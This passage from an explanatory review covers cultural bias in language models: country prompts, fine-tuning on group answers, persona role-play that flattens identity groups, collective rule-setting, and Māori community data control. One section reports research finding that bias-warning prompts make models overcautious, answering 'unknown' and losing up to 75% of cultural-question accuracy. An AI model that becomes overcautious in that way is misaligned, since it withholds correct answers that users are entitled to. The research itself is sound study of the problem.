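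Predictions improved most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India, and on religion. They improved little or not at all for Britain, Canada and the United States, and on trust in institutions. The models seem to represent the broad contrasts between countries better than the finer ones. Models built for a particular language were no better. When Jais, an Arabic model, was asked to predict Arab respondents' answers, its output moved further from them, while the output of all four larger models moved closer.

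A user's mention of their country is most like the second prompt, which barely improved GPT-5.4's answers. That may be acceptable, since someone who asks for a chatbot's opinion isn't necessarily asking for their neighbours' opinions. Matching local attitudes can even do harm. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that models judged a friend's depression as less severe, and recommended a therapist less readily, in Chinese than in English. Although this follows a pattern found in people, the friend may still need a therapist.

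### Fine-tuning on a group's answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the user doesn't have to name a country. Czolgowski and Iyasele tried it on Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters. They first asked the model to answer as a member of each of 63 demographic groups in China, Slovakia and the United States, rating the importance of God from 1 to 10. Its ratings matched those of five American groups least closely. They then trained a small set of added weights on 1,180 answers that those five groups had given to questions on other subjects. The training took less than 15 minutes on one processor.

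The misfit for the five groups fell by 16.8% on average, even though the training included no questions about religion. But it rose by 50.2% on average for the Chinese groups, and 20 of the 23 got worse. The training raised Bielik's ratings for everyone, which suited religious Americans and Slovaks but not secular Chinese people. Afterwards, the five worst-fitting groups all consisted of older Chinese people. The overall change across groups outside the training was not significant, because gains in Slovakia offset losses in China.

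The 50.2% starts from a low base, however. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average Chinese misfit rose from 0.173 to 0.250, which is below the American average of about 0.277 after training. Across all 63 groups, the misfit rose slightly, from about 0.232 to 0.245. Training thus spread the error more evenly between countries but didn't reduce it.

The same method failed on Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model. Training on five Chinese groups made results worse for four of them and barely changed the fifth. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that the model's size and earlier post-training explain the failure, but they tested only two models, one survey question and three countries. The training examples may also have contributed, since each used a group's most common answer as the correct one. This discards disagreement within the group, as a majority vote among annotators does. Fine-tuning to reduce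 dialect bias also had mixed results, narrowing some gaps and widening others.

### Personas that speak for a group

Role-play prompts raise a further problem when someone uses the answers in place of real people's. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people in the United States. The study covered 16 identities, including Black women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to.

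The models' answers often resembled those of outsiders imitating a group more than those of its members. Wang and colleagues expected this because web text seldom identifies its author's group, and text that names a group may well come from outsiders. When asked what life is like for a person with impaired vision, the models were significantly closer to outsiders in 18 of 24 comparisons. The figure was 16 of 24 for nonbinary people and 23 of 24 for white people, so misportrayal doesn't affect only marginalised groups. In one example, a model answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision mentioned being unable to see the border. The researchers argue that misportrayal does more harm to groups with a history of others speaking for them.

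The models also made groups look more uniform than they are. The researchers sorted the answers to each question into five options, and 100 answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three of them. Raising the temperature made GPT-4 write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's. Using a name such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of "a Black man" often brought answers closer to those of Black participants, but this worked less well for white people.

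Personas made little difference when models labelled text as toxic, so a developer can't replace missing Black annotators by telling a model to be Black. Random personal details, such as a cat's name and a favourite meal, produced at least as much variety as race or gender for most of the models, so they can be used instead when the aim is only to collect varied ideas. Wang and colleagues expect the problems to last as long as models learn mainly to predict web text, but the four models they tested are obsolete.

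### Whether less bias means less cultural knowledge

A model that learns to avoid generalising about groups might also stop using what it knows about a culture. *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) tested this with paired questions in Japanese. In one pair, Sato and Suzuki work together and the model is asked who is older. The right answer is "unknown" if the only clue is that Sato is bad with computers, but "Sato" if the clue is that Sato will reach retirement first.

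The researchers gave ten models four prompts intended to reduce bias. The prompts that reduced it most also lowered the accuracy of cultural answers most, by up to 75%, enough to turn a score of 40% into 10%. Scores on a test of general common sense hardly changed. Fine-tuning one model on examples of unbiased answers produced the same trade-off.

The models may not have lost any knowledge, though. A model that always answers "unknown" gets a perfect bias score and fails nearly every cultural question. A warning about stereotypes could therefore cause this result just by making models cautious. The general test had no "unknown" option, so the comparison is uneven. Yamamoto and colleagues also didn't try a prompt that warned against stereotypes while asking the model to use cultural knowledge. Their results show that models can give fewer correct answers when they have the option to abstain,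 and that a bias score alone isn't enough to detect this loss.

### Who votes on the rules

All these remedies leave the choice of rules, groups and thresholds to developers or researchers. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave part of that choice to the public. They recruited 1,002 US adults, who proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable proposals, which left 275, and turned the most widely supported ones into a list of principles. They then trained a model on this list, using Anthropic's method for training models to follow written principles.

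To stop a majority from imposing its rules, they grouped voters with similar opinions into two groups and scored each rule by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose two thirds of voters are in group A, and 95% of A and 50% of B support a rule. Overall support is 80%, but the score is 0.95 × 0.50, or 0.475, which is below the cut-off of about 0.72. A rule with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes.

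*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The multiplication solves this problem for a minority large enough to form its own opinion group, but not for a smaller one. If 20 people in a group of 700 reject a rule, they lower that group's agreement by less than three percentage points.

The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on BBQ than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. But BBQ is a doubtful measure of bias, and Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely the model followed the public's rules. *C3AI* (2025) points out that researchers had not yet tested whether such models follow particular principles.

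The researchers also excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, and they couldn't balance the sample by race because the survey company didn't track it. People outside the United States had no vote. Participants could vote a rule down, but the researchers didn't ask them whether anyone should build the model.

Kirk and colleagues consulted more widely, recruiting 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the replies. Each rating is linked to the rater's profile, so a developer can see whose preferences a model is learning. But everyone had to speak English, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. The UK and US samples had at least 300 people each, which left at most about 900 places for the rest of the world.

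Participants broadly agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers matter, rating these qualities 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their own values at 54 on average, but individual ratings varied widely. Some people may therefore not want the personal tailoring that developers offer as a remedy. The ratings show how people differ, but a developer still has to decide how to combine them.

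### Language data under community control

A community that owns its data can refuse to let others use it, a power that voters and raters lack. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built speech recognition software for the Māori language from its radio archive. According to The Spinoff, the archive holds about 1,000 hours of Māori speech, all contributed with consent, and the contributors keep ownership. Outsiders may use the tools only under a *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence, which bars uses such as discrimination and surveillance.

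Te Hiku's software recognises Māori with 92% accuracy and speech that mixes Māori and English with 82%, according to an article republished by Telkom University (2026). *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) cites Time magazine's report that the software outperformed similar attempts by large international companies. One of those companies, OpenAI, trained its Whisper software on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, of which 1,381 hours, or 0.2%, were in Māori. The Japan Times (2023) reported objections to such collection without consent. Te Hiku therefore seems to have lost little accuracy by asking permission.

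Few communities could copy this easily. Te Hiku had more than 30 years of recordings, and the New Zealand government is funding its next project, Papa Reo, for seven years. According to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*, Papa Reo is meant to help smaller Indigenous communities build their own tools while keeping control of their data.

The power to refuse also has limits. Te Hiku can keep its archive from a company that rejects the licence, but it can't stop the company from training on Māori speech found elsewhere online, as happened with Whisper. Control of recordings also gives Māori no say over how a chatbot trained on English web pages describes them.

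It can also be unclear who may consent. Shedlock, quoted by The Spinoff, regards individual ownership of data as a Pākehā (white New Zealander) idea, because information about a family or tribe belongs to all its members. On that view, a contributor's consent might not be enough. A newer Māori voice model uses the voice of a woman from three tribes. Keegan, the researcher behind it, is discussing an arrangement in which those tribes, instead of his university, would be the model's guardians. A Wellington company has donated the model's hosting and computing power, but only for a year.
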